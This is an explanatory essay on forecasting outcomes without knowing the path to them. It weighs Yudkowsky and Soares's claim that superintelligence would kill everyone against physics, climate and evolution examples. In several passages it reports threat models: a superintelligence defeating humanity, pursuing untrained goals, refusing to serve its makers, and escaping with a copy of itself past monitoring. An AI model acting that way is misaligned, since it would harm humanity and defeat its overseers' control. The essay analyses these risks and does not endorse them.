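# Predicting an outcome with confidence when the path to it is unknown

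## The claim, and the probability needed to judge it

People can sometimes predict how a process will end without knowing the steps in between. If someone drops an ice cube into a glass of hot water, nobody can work out where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later, but everybody expects the cube to melt. People have often been just as sure of an ending, and just as vague about the steps, and turned out to be wrong, so it matters what makes the ice cube prediction different.

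Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made this question important in the debate about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Soares is its president. *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with the ice cube and a lottery ticket. We can expect the ticket to lose without knowing why the buyer will pick certain numbers or which numbers will come up. In physics too, they write, the exact path is often beyond calculation, "but we know where almost all paths lead". They infer that good forecasting is largely a matter of finding the aspects of the future that are predictable even when the details are not. Such an aspect is an *easy call*, while a *hard call* is one that nobody can make with confidence.

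Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. Some are predictions a person could have made decades ago, such as predicting in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. Others are about everyday matters: your next lottery ticket will not win, and the chess engine Stockfish will beat you. One is the general claim that if the laws of physics seem to allow something, somebody will eventually do it. Most of the others concern AI that does not exist yet: artificial minds will exceed human ones, a superintelligence could defeat humanity, it will not dutifully serve its makers, and human extinction will follow. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a hard call which weapon or trick a superintelligence would use, and they also leave the date open.

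One easy call on the list failed. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a Yugoslav air hostess, would die in the crash of her plane. According to Guinness World Records' *Highest fall survived without parachute*, an explosion tore the aircraft apart over Czechoslovakia and she fell 10,160 metres, the only person aboard to survive. A journalistic investigation in 2009 put the break-up at a much lower altitude, though one of the journalists conceded that the evidence was circumstantial. The dispute matters little to the prediction, because a falling body gets within 1% of its final speed after about 573 metres, so any longer fall ends with roughly the same impact. Something about her fall other than its height let her survive. Yudkowsky and Soares cite her in their last chapter as a reason for hope.

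The *outcome* is the end state that someone is predicting, such as the cube having melted, the ticket having lost, or everyone being dead. A *path* is one specific sequence of events that could lead to the outcome or away from it. A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it, between 0 and 1. An easy call is an outcome that deserves a credence near 1 even though each path to it deserves a credence near 0.

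*Calibration* is the match between the credences people state and how often their claims come true. A speaker in an interview published by the Future of Life Institute explains that of 100 things predicted at 50%, about 50 should happen, and that somebody who keeps saying 99% and keeps being wrong will badly mislead listeners. The speaker adds that calibration alone is easy, because a person can get it by answering 50% to everything. It is much harder to give very high or very low probabilities and still be calibrated.

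Vulović's survival proves wrong a forecaster who gave it a probability of zero, but not one who gave it one in ten thousand, since events that unlikely should happen now and then. Quirk takes the book's standard of success to be getting a very high percentage of easy calls right, which allows a few misses. The miss rate is hard to check from a short record, because on any one forecast a calibrated person who says 99.5% and one who says 95% will both most likely be right. Over 200 such forecasts, the first should expect one miss and the second ten.

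### What the forecast is conditional on

A *conditional forecast*, such as the book's title, is a forecast of what happens if a stated condition holds. Kraus (2025) quotes the full claim in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and its condition is more detailed than the title's. The claim is that everyone on Earth will die if someone builds a *superintelligence*, meaning an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like today's understanding of AI. No existing AI system meets the condition, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that one does.

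A credence in the conditional claim differs from a credence that AI will kill everyone. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a superintelligence would kill everybody and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds one. Leaving aside other ways AI might do it, that person's credence in death by AI is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.495. A reader could accept the book's whole argument and still expect to survive if they were confident enough that the international halt Yudkowsky and Soares want would happen. Quirk's review mentions people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades. They were right about the danger but wrong that humanity would go through with it.

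Yudkowsky has not always kept the "if". DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, opens with him telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter. Taken literally, this implies at least a 99.5% chance that someone builds such an AI in the reporter's lifetime, and at least a 99.5% chance that it kills him if they do. Kraus calls such confidence premature. But Yudkowsky said it in conversation, and later in the same profile he complains about people who trade probabilities of doom: "Stop making up these numbers." The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he makes a similar complaint. He says there that a useful number would be conditional on what people do, and that most people lack the calibration training to state one meaningfully. It seems fairer to judge him on the conditional claim, which he and Soares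 chose for the cover of a book.

That post recommends separating two questions: how likely catastrophe is if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and how likely it is all things considered. One commenter objects that the techniques will have changed by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, so an estimate for present techniques may greatly overstate the real risk. The phrase "anything remotely like" in the book's condition allows for some of that change, though how much is open to dispute. A narrow condition makes the forecast easier to defend but less informative about what will happen.

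The outcome also needs to be defined carefully. Another commenter points out that "doom" can mean an AI takeover, human extinction from any cause, extinction caused by AI, or the loss of everything valuable in the future, and thinks the probabilities of these differ a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone dies, so a future in which people live on under the control of machines would count against their forecast, however bad it was.

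### Averaging over the paths

Once the condition and the outcome are fixed, a standard rule connects the paths to the forecast. Suppose a forecaster lists the paths in such a way that exactly one of them will happen. The law of total probability then gives the probability of the outcome O:

P(O) = Σ P(path i) × P(O | path i)

P(path i) is the probability that events take path i, P(O | path i) is the probability of the outcome if they do, and Σ means adding up the products over all paths. In a conditional forecast the condition applies to every probability, so the path probabilities add up to 1 among the futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence. If a path were described in full detail, P(O | path i) would be 0 or 1, because the description would include the outcome. Nobody can list paths in that much detail, so a forecaster groups many similar sequences into one path and gives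 the outcome a probability between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is a weighted average, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. If the outcome has a probability of at least 0.99 on every path, it has a probability of at least 0.99 overall, whatever the weights. A forecaster can therefore be confident of the outcome without knowing the path. For example, a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations. A ticket has the same probability of losing the jackpot however the buyer chose the numbers, so learning how they chose would not change the forecast.

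When the outcome is likelier on some paths than on others, the weights start to matter. Take three paths:

| Path | Weight, P(path) | Probability of the outcome on that path | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.297 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.872 |

A forecaster who had studied A and B carefully would have covered four fifths of the weight and found near-certainty on both paths, yet the overall probability is only 0.872. The outcome fails to happen with probability 0.128, about one time in eight, and path C contributes 0.12 of that 0.128. The 0.40 for C may be just a middling number that a sensible person gives after admitting to having no idea how things would go there. One poorly understood path with a fifth of the weight is therefore enough to remove near-certainty. If the forecaster did not know the weights either, the answer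 could lie anywhere from 0.40 to 0.99.

So we can be confident of an outcome without knowing the path only if the outcome is nearly certain on almost all paths, weighted by their probability. Even if it is certain on every other path, the paths where it is an even bet can have a combined probability of at most 20% for an overall credence of 0.90, 2% for 0.99, and 1% for 0.995. The number of such paths doesn't matter. A million ways for the outcome to fail barely lower the credence if their combined probability is one in a thousand.

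The objections to the book are easier to weigh in this form. Kraus says that the book's case depends on how hard it is to *align* a superintelligence (to get it to have the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens in the world before anyone builds one. For each, Kraus describes ways people might survive. Researchers could use weaker AI systems to speed up alignment work, monitoring and better security could stop a hostile system from escaping with a copy of itself, or visible accidents could alarm the public and lead governments to step in.

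Yudkowsky and Soares can argue against any path of this kind either that it is very unlikely or that everyone dies on it anyway. They give the second reply to the idea that AI systems will help with alignment, saying that a system able to find the needed techniques by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They give the first reply to the idea that public alarm will help, saying that humanity is not good at responding to shocks.

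Kraus is unpersuaded and finds it "hard to rule out" that near-future systems will be clever enough to help and well enough aligned not to kill anyone. A path with a probability of one in a thousand is also hard to rule out, and it would barely change the forecast. But if survival has a 50% chance on Kraus's paths, they need a combined probability of only a little over 2% to push the credence below 0.99. Somebody who claims 99% therefore has to put that combined probability at about 2% or less. Analogies to space probes and nuclear reactors, which supply much of the book's case that alignment is hard, are too imprecise for telling 2% from 10%.

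The same test applies to confident optimists. A person who is 99% sure that superintelligence would turn out well has to show that people survive on nearly all the paths, again weighted by probability. Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on this point for readers who cannot judge the argument, writing that such readers can at least see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Quirk agrees, and also accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Quirk doubts that it would certainly choose to, or that it would certainly refuse to serve its makers, but considers a 10% risk reason enough not to build it.

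### Three grounds for near-certainty

Quirk's one complaint about the ice-cube passage is that it hints at the confidence people have in a natural law. Yudkowsky does talk this way elsewhere. When the New York Times reporter asked whether recent research had changed his mind, he compared the question to asking a physicist whether new discoveries had cast doubt on rocks falling off cliffs. But people are not confident in all the easy calls on Quirk's list for the same reason.

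The ice cube melts without anything trying to melt it, because nearly all the ways its molecules could move end in liquid water. The forecast is only as good as the rule for weighting those possibilities, and for ice, physics supplies the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about an AI's goals. They argue that just as evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce but left them craving ice cream, training will leave an AI with strange goals that nobody chose. Hardly any of those goals, they argue, would be best served by keeping humans around. It is much less clear whether a comparable rule exists for weighting an AI's possible goals.

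Chess is different, because an agent steers towards the result. Many legal sequences of moves end with Stockfish losing, so nobody could forecast its win by counting possible games. The forecast is safe because Stockfish chooses each move in reply to the opponent's last one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the engine "wants" to win, meaning only that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits openings. A forecast of this kind depends on correctly judging what the agent is steering towards and how far it outclasses whatever opposes it.

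Other outcomes can be reached by many separate routes. Quirk observes that the book describes several ways a superintelligence could win, that only one of them has to work, and that a reader who focuses on how implausible one scenario is may miss this. The strength of this point depends on how independent the routes are, since one obstacle might block them all.

The prediction of extinction depends on all of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Chess provides good evidence that a much stronger player achieves its goal, but no evidence about what a superintelligence's goal would be. People know Stockfish's goal because programmers put it there, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can do the same with modern AI.

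## Ice, coins and climate: when almost every path ends the same way

Yudkowsky and Soares's ice cube is the easiest of their examples to check, because physicists know how to count its possible futures. Ludwig Boltzmann worked out the method in the late nineteenth century. Nobody doubts that the ice will melt, but people still argue about why the method works.

### Counting the ways to be melted

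A *microstate* is a complete description of a physical system: the position and momentum of every particle in it. A *macrostate* is what somebody could observe without tracking particles, such as the temperature of the water and how much of it is frozen. A great many microstates look the same from outside and so belong to the same macrostate. The entropy S of a macrostate depends on how many there are:

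S = k ln W

Here W is the number of microstates, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Strictly, W is a volume rather than a number because positions and momenta vary continuously, and Goldstein (2001) writes the formula that way in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, although Uffink (2024) notes that he never wrote it down himself.

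If a change raises the entropy by ΔS, it multiplies the number of microstates by e^(ΔS/k). To find ΔS for melting, take one gram of ice at 0°C in water held at 80°C. Melting the ice takes 334 joules of heat, which flow from the water. A body at absolute temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it absorbs heat Q, and loses Q/T when it releases that heat.

| | Heat | Temperature | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
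| Ice | gains 334 J | 273.15 K | +1.223 J/K |
| Water | loses 334 J | 353.15 K | −0.946 J/K |
| Together | | | +0.277 J/K |

Dividing 0.277 by k gives about 2 × 10²², so melted arrangements of the ice and water outnumber frozen ones by a factor of about e^(2×10²²), a number with more than 8 × 10²¹ digits. A gram of water contains about 3.3 × 10²² molecules, so we would get the same factor if melting multiplied the number of arrangements by 1.8 for each molecule. That modest advantage becomes overwhelming only because there are so many molecules.

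The calculation assumes the water stays at 80°C, as it would in a huge tank, though water in a real glass would cool a little. It leaves out the glass and the slight shrinkage of ice as it melts. It also stops when the ice has become water at 0°C. Warming that gram of water to 80°C would add roughly another 0.13 J/K, which favours melting even more.

The water's temperature matters much more than any of this. If the water is only a hundredth of a degree above freezing, the factor drops to about e^(3×10¹⁸), which is still more than enough to predict melting with confidence. If the cube sits in a freezer at −5°C, melting would lower the total entropy, so the ice stays frozen. A forecaster needs to know whether the surroundings are above or below freezing, but doesn't need to know anything about the individual molecules.

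The number of particles matters too. Goldstein considers a gas that fills a box and asks what share of its microstates have every molecule in one particular half. Each molecule can be in either half, so the share is one in 2^N for N molecules. With ten molecules that is one in 1,024, and anybody who watched for a while would see it happen. With a hundred it is about one in 10³⁰. Lebowitz, in *Statistical Mechanics*, quotes James Clerk Maxwell making the same point about the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy does not decrease in an isolated system. Maxwell observed that small groups of molecules violate it all the time.

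### Coin tosses and the error they share

Coin tosses show the same effect. Any particular sequence of 10,000 fair tosses has a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹⁰, so nobody could predict the sequence, but the chance of getting between 48% and 52% heads is over 99.99%. The number of heads in n tosses has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of √(n/4). For 10,000 tosses this is 50, so the limits of 4,800 and 5,200 heads are four standard deviations from the average of 5,000. With only 100 tosses, the chance of getting between 48% and 52% heads is 38%.

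The law of large numbers explains this. As the number of independent tosses grows, the share of heads tends to get closer to the coin's probability of heads. Lavis says in *Boltzmann and Gibbs* that the usual increase in entropy needs no explanation beyond this law.

It matters that the tosses are independent. For example, a bag might hold two bent coins, one that lands heads 40% of the time and another that lands heads 60% of the time. Somebody picks one without looking and tosses it 10,000 times. The chance of heads on the first toss is still 50%, just as with a fair coin. But the share of heads will end up near 40% or near 60%, and the chance that it falls between 48% and 52% is less than one in 10⁵⁰. A forecaster who assumed the coin was fair would have put that chance above 99.99%.

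Some algebra shows why more tosses don't help. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the share of heads is

0.01 + 0.24/n

The first term comes from not knowing which coin is being tossed, and it stays the same however large n is. The second comes from chance in the tosses and shrinks as n grows. The standard deviation is therefore 0.111 after 100 tosses and 0.100 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. For a coin known to be fair, it would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 over the same range.

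This is worrying because the connection between tosses is so weak. The correlation between any two of them is only 0.04, and to be fairly sure of detecting it, someone would need thousands of pairs of tosses, with a newly picked coin for each pair. Yet it is enough to make a nearly certain outcome nearly impossible. After 100 tosses, it is usually possible to tell which coin was picked, but that doesn't help someone who has to make the forecast before the first toss.

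The ice has a factor of this kind, the temperature of its surroundings. If a faulty thermometer reads 80°C inside a freezer, the same error affects the calculation for every molecule, and the forecast that the ice will melt is wrong. So nobody should put the probability that a particular cube fails to melt as low as one in e^(2×10²²). The chance of a wrong temperature reading is vastly larger than that, and it doesn't shrink as the cube gets bigger.

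### The method of arbitrary functions

A forecast about coins or molecules depends on how likely the various starting points are, and usually nobody has measured that. Henri Poincaré found cases in which these probabilities hardly matter. In *Rouge et Noir*, he imagines a wheel divided into many equal compartments, alternately red and black, and asks how likely a spin is to end on red. The color depends on the total angle θ of the spin, and he admits that he doesn't know how probable each angle is. He calls this unknown distribution φ(θ) and continues without specifying it.

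He needs to assume only that φ changes smoothly. The ball is then about as likely to stop in a narrow red compartment as in the black one next to it. Adding up all the pairs gives red a probability close to ½.

Suppose each compartment is ε wide, φ changes by at most M per unit of angle, and the possible angles cover a range L. The probabilities of neighbouring red and black compartments then differ by at most Mε². There are about L/(2ε) such pairs, so the total probabilities of red and black differ by at most about MLε/2. Halving the width of the compartments halves this limit, whatever the exact shape of φ.

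The smoothness assumption is weak, but it can fail. Suppose a wheel has 36 compartments of 10° each, alternately red and black, and the croupier's spins follow a bell curve around the angle he aims for. If the standard deviation is 10°, red comes up between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time wherever he aims. If he has practised until it is 2°, he can aim at the middle of a red compartment and hit red about 99% of the time. Someone betting at his table would then need to know a great deal about his technique, which they could ignore with an ordinary croupier.

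The philosopher Michael Strevens generalised the method in his 2003 book *Bigger than Chaos*. According to Filomeno's (2014) review, the book is about why some complex systems show simple regularities. Strevens divides the possible starting conditions into small neighbourhoods. In some systems the same share of each neighbourhood leads to the outcome, a property he calls *microconstancy*. Any fairly smooth distribution of starting conditions will then give the outcome a probability close to that share. He uses this idea to explain why ecologists can predict the size of an animal population without following each animal, and why gases behave so simply.

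On the wheel, half the starting conditions in any small range lead to each outcome, so the method gives a reliable probability of 50% rather than near-certainty. Near-certainty comes from adding up many spins, as with the coins, or from a system in which nearly all the starting conditions in every small range lead to the same outcome. Forecasting without knowing the starting conditions requires knowing the mechanism well enough to say where small differences in them lead.

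### Motion in reverse

The laws of motion that Boltzmann used work equally well backwards. Josef Loschmidt objected that this undermines any attempt to derive the second law from them. If somebody reversed the velocity of every molecule in the glass after the cube had melted, the molecules would retrace their paths and the cube would form again. Ernst Zermelo added that a theorem of Poincaré's implies that an isolated system must eventually return close to its initial state.

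Boltzmann granted that such motions are possible. He claimed only that the vast majority of microstates lead to higher entropy, and Loschmidt's reversed molecules belong to the tiny remainder. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a thousand ones in a row are possible and concludes that his dice must be loaded because he has never seen it happen. Goldstein estimates that a gas of 10²⁰ particles would take about 10^(10²⁰) units of time to return to one half of its box, a number so large that the choice of unit makes no practical difference.

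Loschmidt's point causes more trouble when someone applies the counting to the past. Nearly all the microstates of a half-melted cube lead to a more melted one later. Since the laws are symmetrical in time, nearly all of them also come from a more melted one earlier. The counting that predicts the puddle therefore also implies that the half-melted cube formed from a puddle, when it actually came from a freezer.

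The standard remedy is to count only the microstates that the system could have reached from its low-entropy start (Frigg 2009, *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*). Goldstein traces such starts back from the freezer to the sun and then to the early universe, whose initial state, by Roger Penrose's estimate, took up about one part in 10^(10¹²³) of the possibilities. The count is therefore reliable only when combined with the historical fact of a low-entropy start, which counting cannot reveal.

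Experimenters have done something close to what Loschmidt imagined, as Samaniego (2013) describes in *Causality and Intervention in the Spin-Echo Experiments*. The nuclei in a sample of glycerine act as tiny magnets in a strong magnetic field, and a pulse of radio waves lines them up so that together they give off a signal. They rotate at slightly different rates because the field is not quite even across the sample. After a time τ they point in all directions and the signal has vanished. A second pulse then flips them over, which puts the fastest nuclei furthest behind. They catch up, and at time 2τ the signal comes back.

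Erwin Hahn, who first did the experiment in 1950, compared the nuclei to runners who start together and spread out along the track. If they all turn around at the same moment and each runs back at the same speed as before, they reach the starting line together.

Some writers have thought the echo violates the second law. Samaniego reports that John Blatt, and later Katinka Ridderbos and Michael Redhead, denied this, arguing that the order was no longer visible but survived in the correlations between nuclei. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, says that the spins never became disordered, because the direction of each one still depended on the local field strength. Each repetition gives a weaker echo, since the nuclei lose energy to their surroundings and the jostling of the glycerine molecules disturbs their rates, until no pulse can bring the signal back.

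A forecaster who saw only that the signal had disappeared, and who gave every arrangement of the nuclei equal weight, would have been almost certain that the signal would not return. They would have missed both the hidden order and the experimenter with the second pulse. Nobody has a pulse that could reverse the molecules of a melted ice cube, but interactions between particles may not always prevent reversal. Jeener cites work by Won-Kyu Rhim, Alexander Pines and John Waugh, who apparently reversed the behaviour of interacting spins in solids for a limited time, without breaking any law of thermodynamics.

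### Does typicality explain equilibrium?

Boltzmann's reply to Loschmidt depends on the claim that nearly all microstates behave in the expected way. Writers on the subject call a property *typical* if the cases that have it make up at least 1 − ε of the total, where ε is very small. Calculating that share requires a *measure*, a rule for weighting the possibilities. Everyone in this dispute uses volume in the space of positions and momenta as the measure for microstates, but they disagree about whether typicality explains why systems reach equilibrium, the macrostate of highest entropy.

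In Goldstein's example, the gas's non-equilibrium microstates take up about one part in 10^(10²⁰) of the volume. He writes that either the laws of motion or the gas's starting state would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep the gas from reaching equilibrium fairly quickly. Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, answers that a large region does not attract anything merely by being large. In an example he takes from Jos Uffink, the line that a system traces through the space of microstates over all time has no volume, so practically all microstates lie off it, yet the system never leaves it.

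There are also physical examples. Frigg mentions a collection of oscillators, such as weights on springs, that have no influence on one another. If one of them starts with all the energy, it keeps it forever, even though there are far more arrangements in which the energy is spread among them. The ice cube is another example if it is sealed in a perfectly insulated flask before being put in the hot water. Melted arrangements still outnumber frozen ones by the same enormous factor, but the cube stays frozen because no heat can get in.

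In *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems*, Goldstein and Lebowitz (2004) make the more careful claim that, within each macrostate, the microstates that go on to violate the second law noticeably take up a vanishingly small share of the volume. They base this on the large differences in size between macrostates. Frigg accepts that these differences are compatible with the claim but denies that they imply it. Whether a microstate leads to higher or lower entropy depends on the laws of motion, and he thinks an argument that leaves those laws out cannot succeed.

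The two sides may be closer than they appear in the papers. Frigg reports that Goldstein and the physicist Nino Zanghì told him they held neither of these views and had meant something closer to a third. In this version, equilibrium states are typical and the system's law of motion is typical among possible laws, so typical starting states reach equilibrium. Frigg calls this promising, but it requires a definition of "most possible laws of motion". No natural measure exists for such laws, so he uses a notion of "most" from topology instead.

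In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) argue that typical laws for gases are *epsilon-ergodic*. Roughly, from all but a very small share of starting states, a gas passes through every region of its possible states and spends time in each in proportion to that region's volume. If they are right, the large size of the equilibrium region explains why the gas ends up there, because the gas does move through its possible states.

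Frigg seems clearly right on the narrow point. The number of ways to reach an outcome is a reason to expect it only if something moves the system between possibilities, as collisions between molecules do in a glass of water.

### Warming without weather

We can predict some end states with hardly any counting of paths, because a physical constraint rules out the paths that end elsewhere. The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating heat into space. If greenhouse gases reduce the loss, the planet has to warm until the loss matches the gain again. Storms and ocean currents move heat around and can make a given year warmer or cooler, but they can't keep supplying energy for decades. Scientists can therefore predict the temperature trend without knowing whether it will rain in Paris on a certain day in 2060.

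The constraint determines the direction of the change better than its size. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air shifts the balance by about 3.7 watts per square metre. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at about 255 K, which emits about 3.8 watts per square metre more for each degree it warms. A warming of about 1°C would therefore restore the balance if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. Melting ice also exposes darker ground, and clouds shift. The final warming depends on how large these effects are.

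Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked how such forecasts had turned out. They searched papers published before the early 1990s for projections of both global temperature and carbon dioxide, and found 14 in 11 papers. Adding the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change brought the total to 17. They compared each with observed temperatures from its year of publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They left the panel's fourth report out of the main analysis because ten years is too short a period to separate a trend from natural variation.

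Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming, meaning the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four had projected too much warming and three too little. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a forecast of no change. The average score was 0.69 and the lowest was 0.19, so every projection did better than a forecast of no change.

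A climate projection forecasts the warming that will follow if people emit certain amounts of greenhouse gas. Emissions depend on economics and politics, which the physics doesn't describe. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared projected and observed warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

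In 1988, James Hansen presented warming projections to the US Congress. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error arose because levels of methane and of industrial gases called halocarbons rose less than he had assumed. The warming his model produced for a given forcing was consistent with observations, but as an unconditional forecast the projection was badly wrong about the amount of warming, though right about the direction.

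The 17 projections in this record are not fully independent. Three are scenarios from Hansen's one model, two more come from a single 1981 paper, and the groups relied on much of the same physics. Some of their success was also luck. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once to a change in forcing, which ignored the oceans' slow uptake of heat and made the projected warming too fast. The same models left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made it too slow, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

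RealClimate (2019) says the results should increase confidence that models are right "for mostly the right reasons", but that real uncertainty remains about how sensitive the climate is. That seems fair, since the record strongly supports a forecast of warming but gives much weaker support to any exact figure.

The early projections are more impressive than their scores suggest, because they went against the recent trend. In the early 1970s the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, so a forecaster who extended the recent temperature record would have predicted further cooling. Forecasters who worked from the energy balance correctly predicted warming instead.

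### Fisher's sex ratio

Biologists can explain why most species produce about as many males as females without knowing the history of any of them. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* (Osborne, 1996) sets out the argument, which is usually credited to Ronald Fisher. When females are scarcer than males, a newborn female has better prospects of mating and can expect more offspring. Parents with a genetic tendency to have daughters then have more grandchildren than average, so the tendency spreads and female births become more common. The advantage fades as the ratio approaches one to one. The same reasoning applies if males are the scarcer sex.

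Every child has one father and one mother. If a generation of 500 males and 1,000 females has 3,000 offspring, the males therefore average six each and the females three. A son in that generation gives his parents twice as many grandchildren, on average, as a daughter does. This advantage disappears only when the numbers of males and females are equal.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used this case against the view that explaining an event means describing what caused it. Fisher's argument shows that the population's sex ratio would have ended near one to one from a wide range of starting points, whichever possible history took place. It leaves out what the ratio was a thousand generations ago and which mutations and accidents moved it. Sober calls Fisher's argument an *equilibrium explanation*, and thinks we learn more from it than we would from the actual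 history.

The even sex ratio is also the clearest case of a confident forecast that does not depend on the number of possibilities. Populations end up with an even ratio because any departure from it creates pressure back towards it, not because even ratios outnumber the others a species might have. To be confident of the outcome, one has to know that this pressure exists and is stronger than whatever disturbs the ratio.

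Fisher's argument also predicts when the sex ratio will be uneven, and in which direction. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, exceptions to the even ratio come from breaking one of the argument's assumptions. Strictly, the equilibrium is for parents to devote equal total resources to sons and daughters. If a daughter takes twice the resources to raise that a son does, parents should have two sons for every daughter. The argument also assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers mate with their sisters before the sisters leave the place where they hatched. A mother there gains little from extra sons, so her brood is mostly female. Exceptions in the predicted direction are better evidence for the argument than another species with an even ratio.

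### What these forecasts rest on

We can be confident that ice will melt without settling the dispute about typicality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) says that the field still has no generally accepted theoretical framework. That is tolerable because the second law of thermodynamics has been tested in every engine and refrigerator ever built. Goldstein gives theory more of the credit, saying we believe perpetual motion machines are impossible mainly because Boltzmann explained why, and less because nobody has built one. But we trust Boltzmann's explanation in part because it agrees with a great many measurements. An unresolved argument about why the counting works is a much more serious gap when there is no tested law.

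The measure needs its own justification. For 10,000 coin tosses, we could give equal weight to every sequence of tosses or to every possible number of heads from 0 to 10,000. Weighting sequences equally puts more than 99.99% of the probability between 48% and 52% heads, while weighting totals equally puts 4% there. Both rules treat some set of possibilities evenly, and only experience with real coins shows that the sequence rule is right.

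Goldstein requires a measure for microstates that people could have agreed on before they looked at the result they want to explain. He adds that the measure should fit the laws of motion. Volume does, because a set of microstates keeps the same volume as it evolves. Lebowitz says that without this constancy, connecting volume with probability would be impossible, or at least very problematic. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (Werndl, 2013) still treats the choice of measure as needing thorough justification, even though the equations in this field are known.

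Even with a good law and a good measure, an error common to all the paths can spoil the forecast, as with the bent coins. Finding such an error requires comparing the forecast with something that does not share it. Seventeen climate models that agree with one another might all be wrong about clouds. Their agreement with thermometers is better evidence, because a mistake about clouds in the models does not affect the thermometers.

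Finally, counting works only when nobody can steer towards the rare cases. If somebody can, an outcome's rarity among the possibilities is a poor guide to whether it will happen. Boltzmann's dice player had never seen a thousand ones in a row, and he was wrong to suspect his dice for that reason. If he did see a thousand ones, he would be right to suspect them, since a person with loaded dice is a much more likely cause than luck. A skilled croupier can make red come up nearly every time, and anyone who wants the ice cube to stay frozen can move the glass to a freezer.

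## Predicting that the stronger player wins without knowing the moves

Somebody who steers towards a rare outcome can ruin a forecast based on counting, but steering also makes some outcomes easier to predict. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is far too weak a player to see the difference between them. He could only guess the best move in each position, so he would make the same guess for either man. He still believes Kasparov is the better player, and he asks what he should expect as a result.

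He answers that he should expect the final position to be a win for Kasparov. He doesn't know which of the vast number of winning positions will come up, but a draw or a loss would count against his belief. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a win.

In his other example, he is in a city he doesn't know and a friend drives him to the airport. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is sure enough of arriving that he relies on the ride to catch a flight. If there were 20 such junctions, there would be about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. Hardly any of them end at the airport, so someone who considered them all equally likely would predict that he would miss his flight.

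The friend gets to the airport by choosing each turn according to where the car is at the time. If roadworks close one street, or something else disrupts the route, the friend goes another way and still gets there. Yudkowsky can predict this without knowing where they start, but he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

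Yudkowsky later called this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who argued that people cannot predict what minds greater than their own would do. The stronger a chess player is compared with us, the less sure we are of their moves and the surer we are that they will win. Anyone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play as well as Kasparov by making them.

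### The driver, the pinball and the thermostat

One reader of the essay objected that we can predict where a pinball will end up without calculating its bounces, even though the gravity that pulls it into the hole at the bottom isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A driver going to the airport may first head away from it to reach a motorway, but a pinball blocked by a ledge stays on the ledge.

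A third reader said that the two forecasts require different knowledge. With the probabilities of each bounce, we could work out where the ball will end up without mentioning a goal, but the reader thought that probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict his result. Strictly, they would be enough if they were accurate for every position. A weak player, though, has only one set of guesses for both Kasparov and Mr. G, which makes the game look even. The weak player has to learn who is better in some other way, usually from past results.

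The best objection came from a reader who knew control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity steady. A thermostat isn't intelligent, but if someone sets it to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature for months without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader found this unsurprising, since a control system acts in whatever way will produce the result. That seems right, and it makes Yudkowsky's examples less remarkable, but the predictions are just as good.

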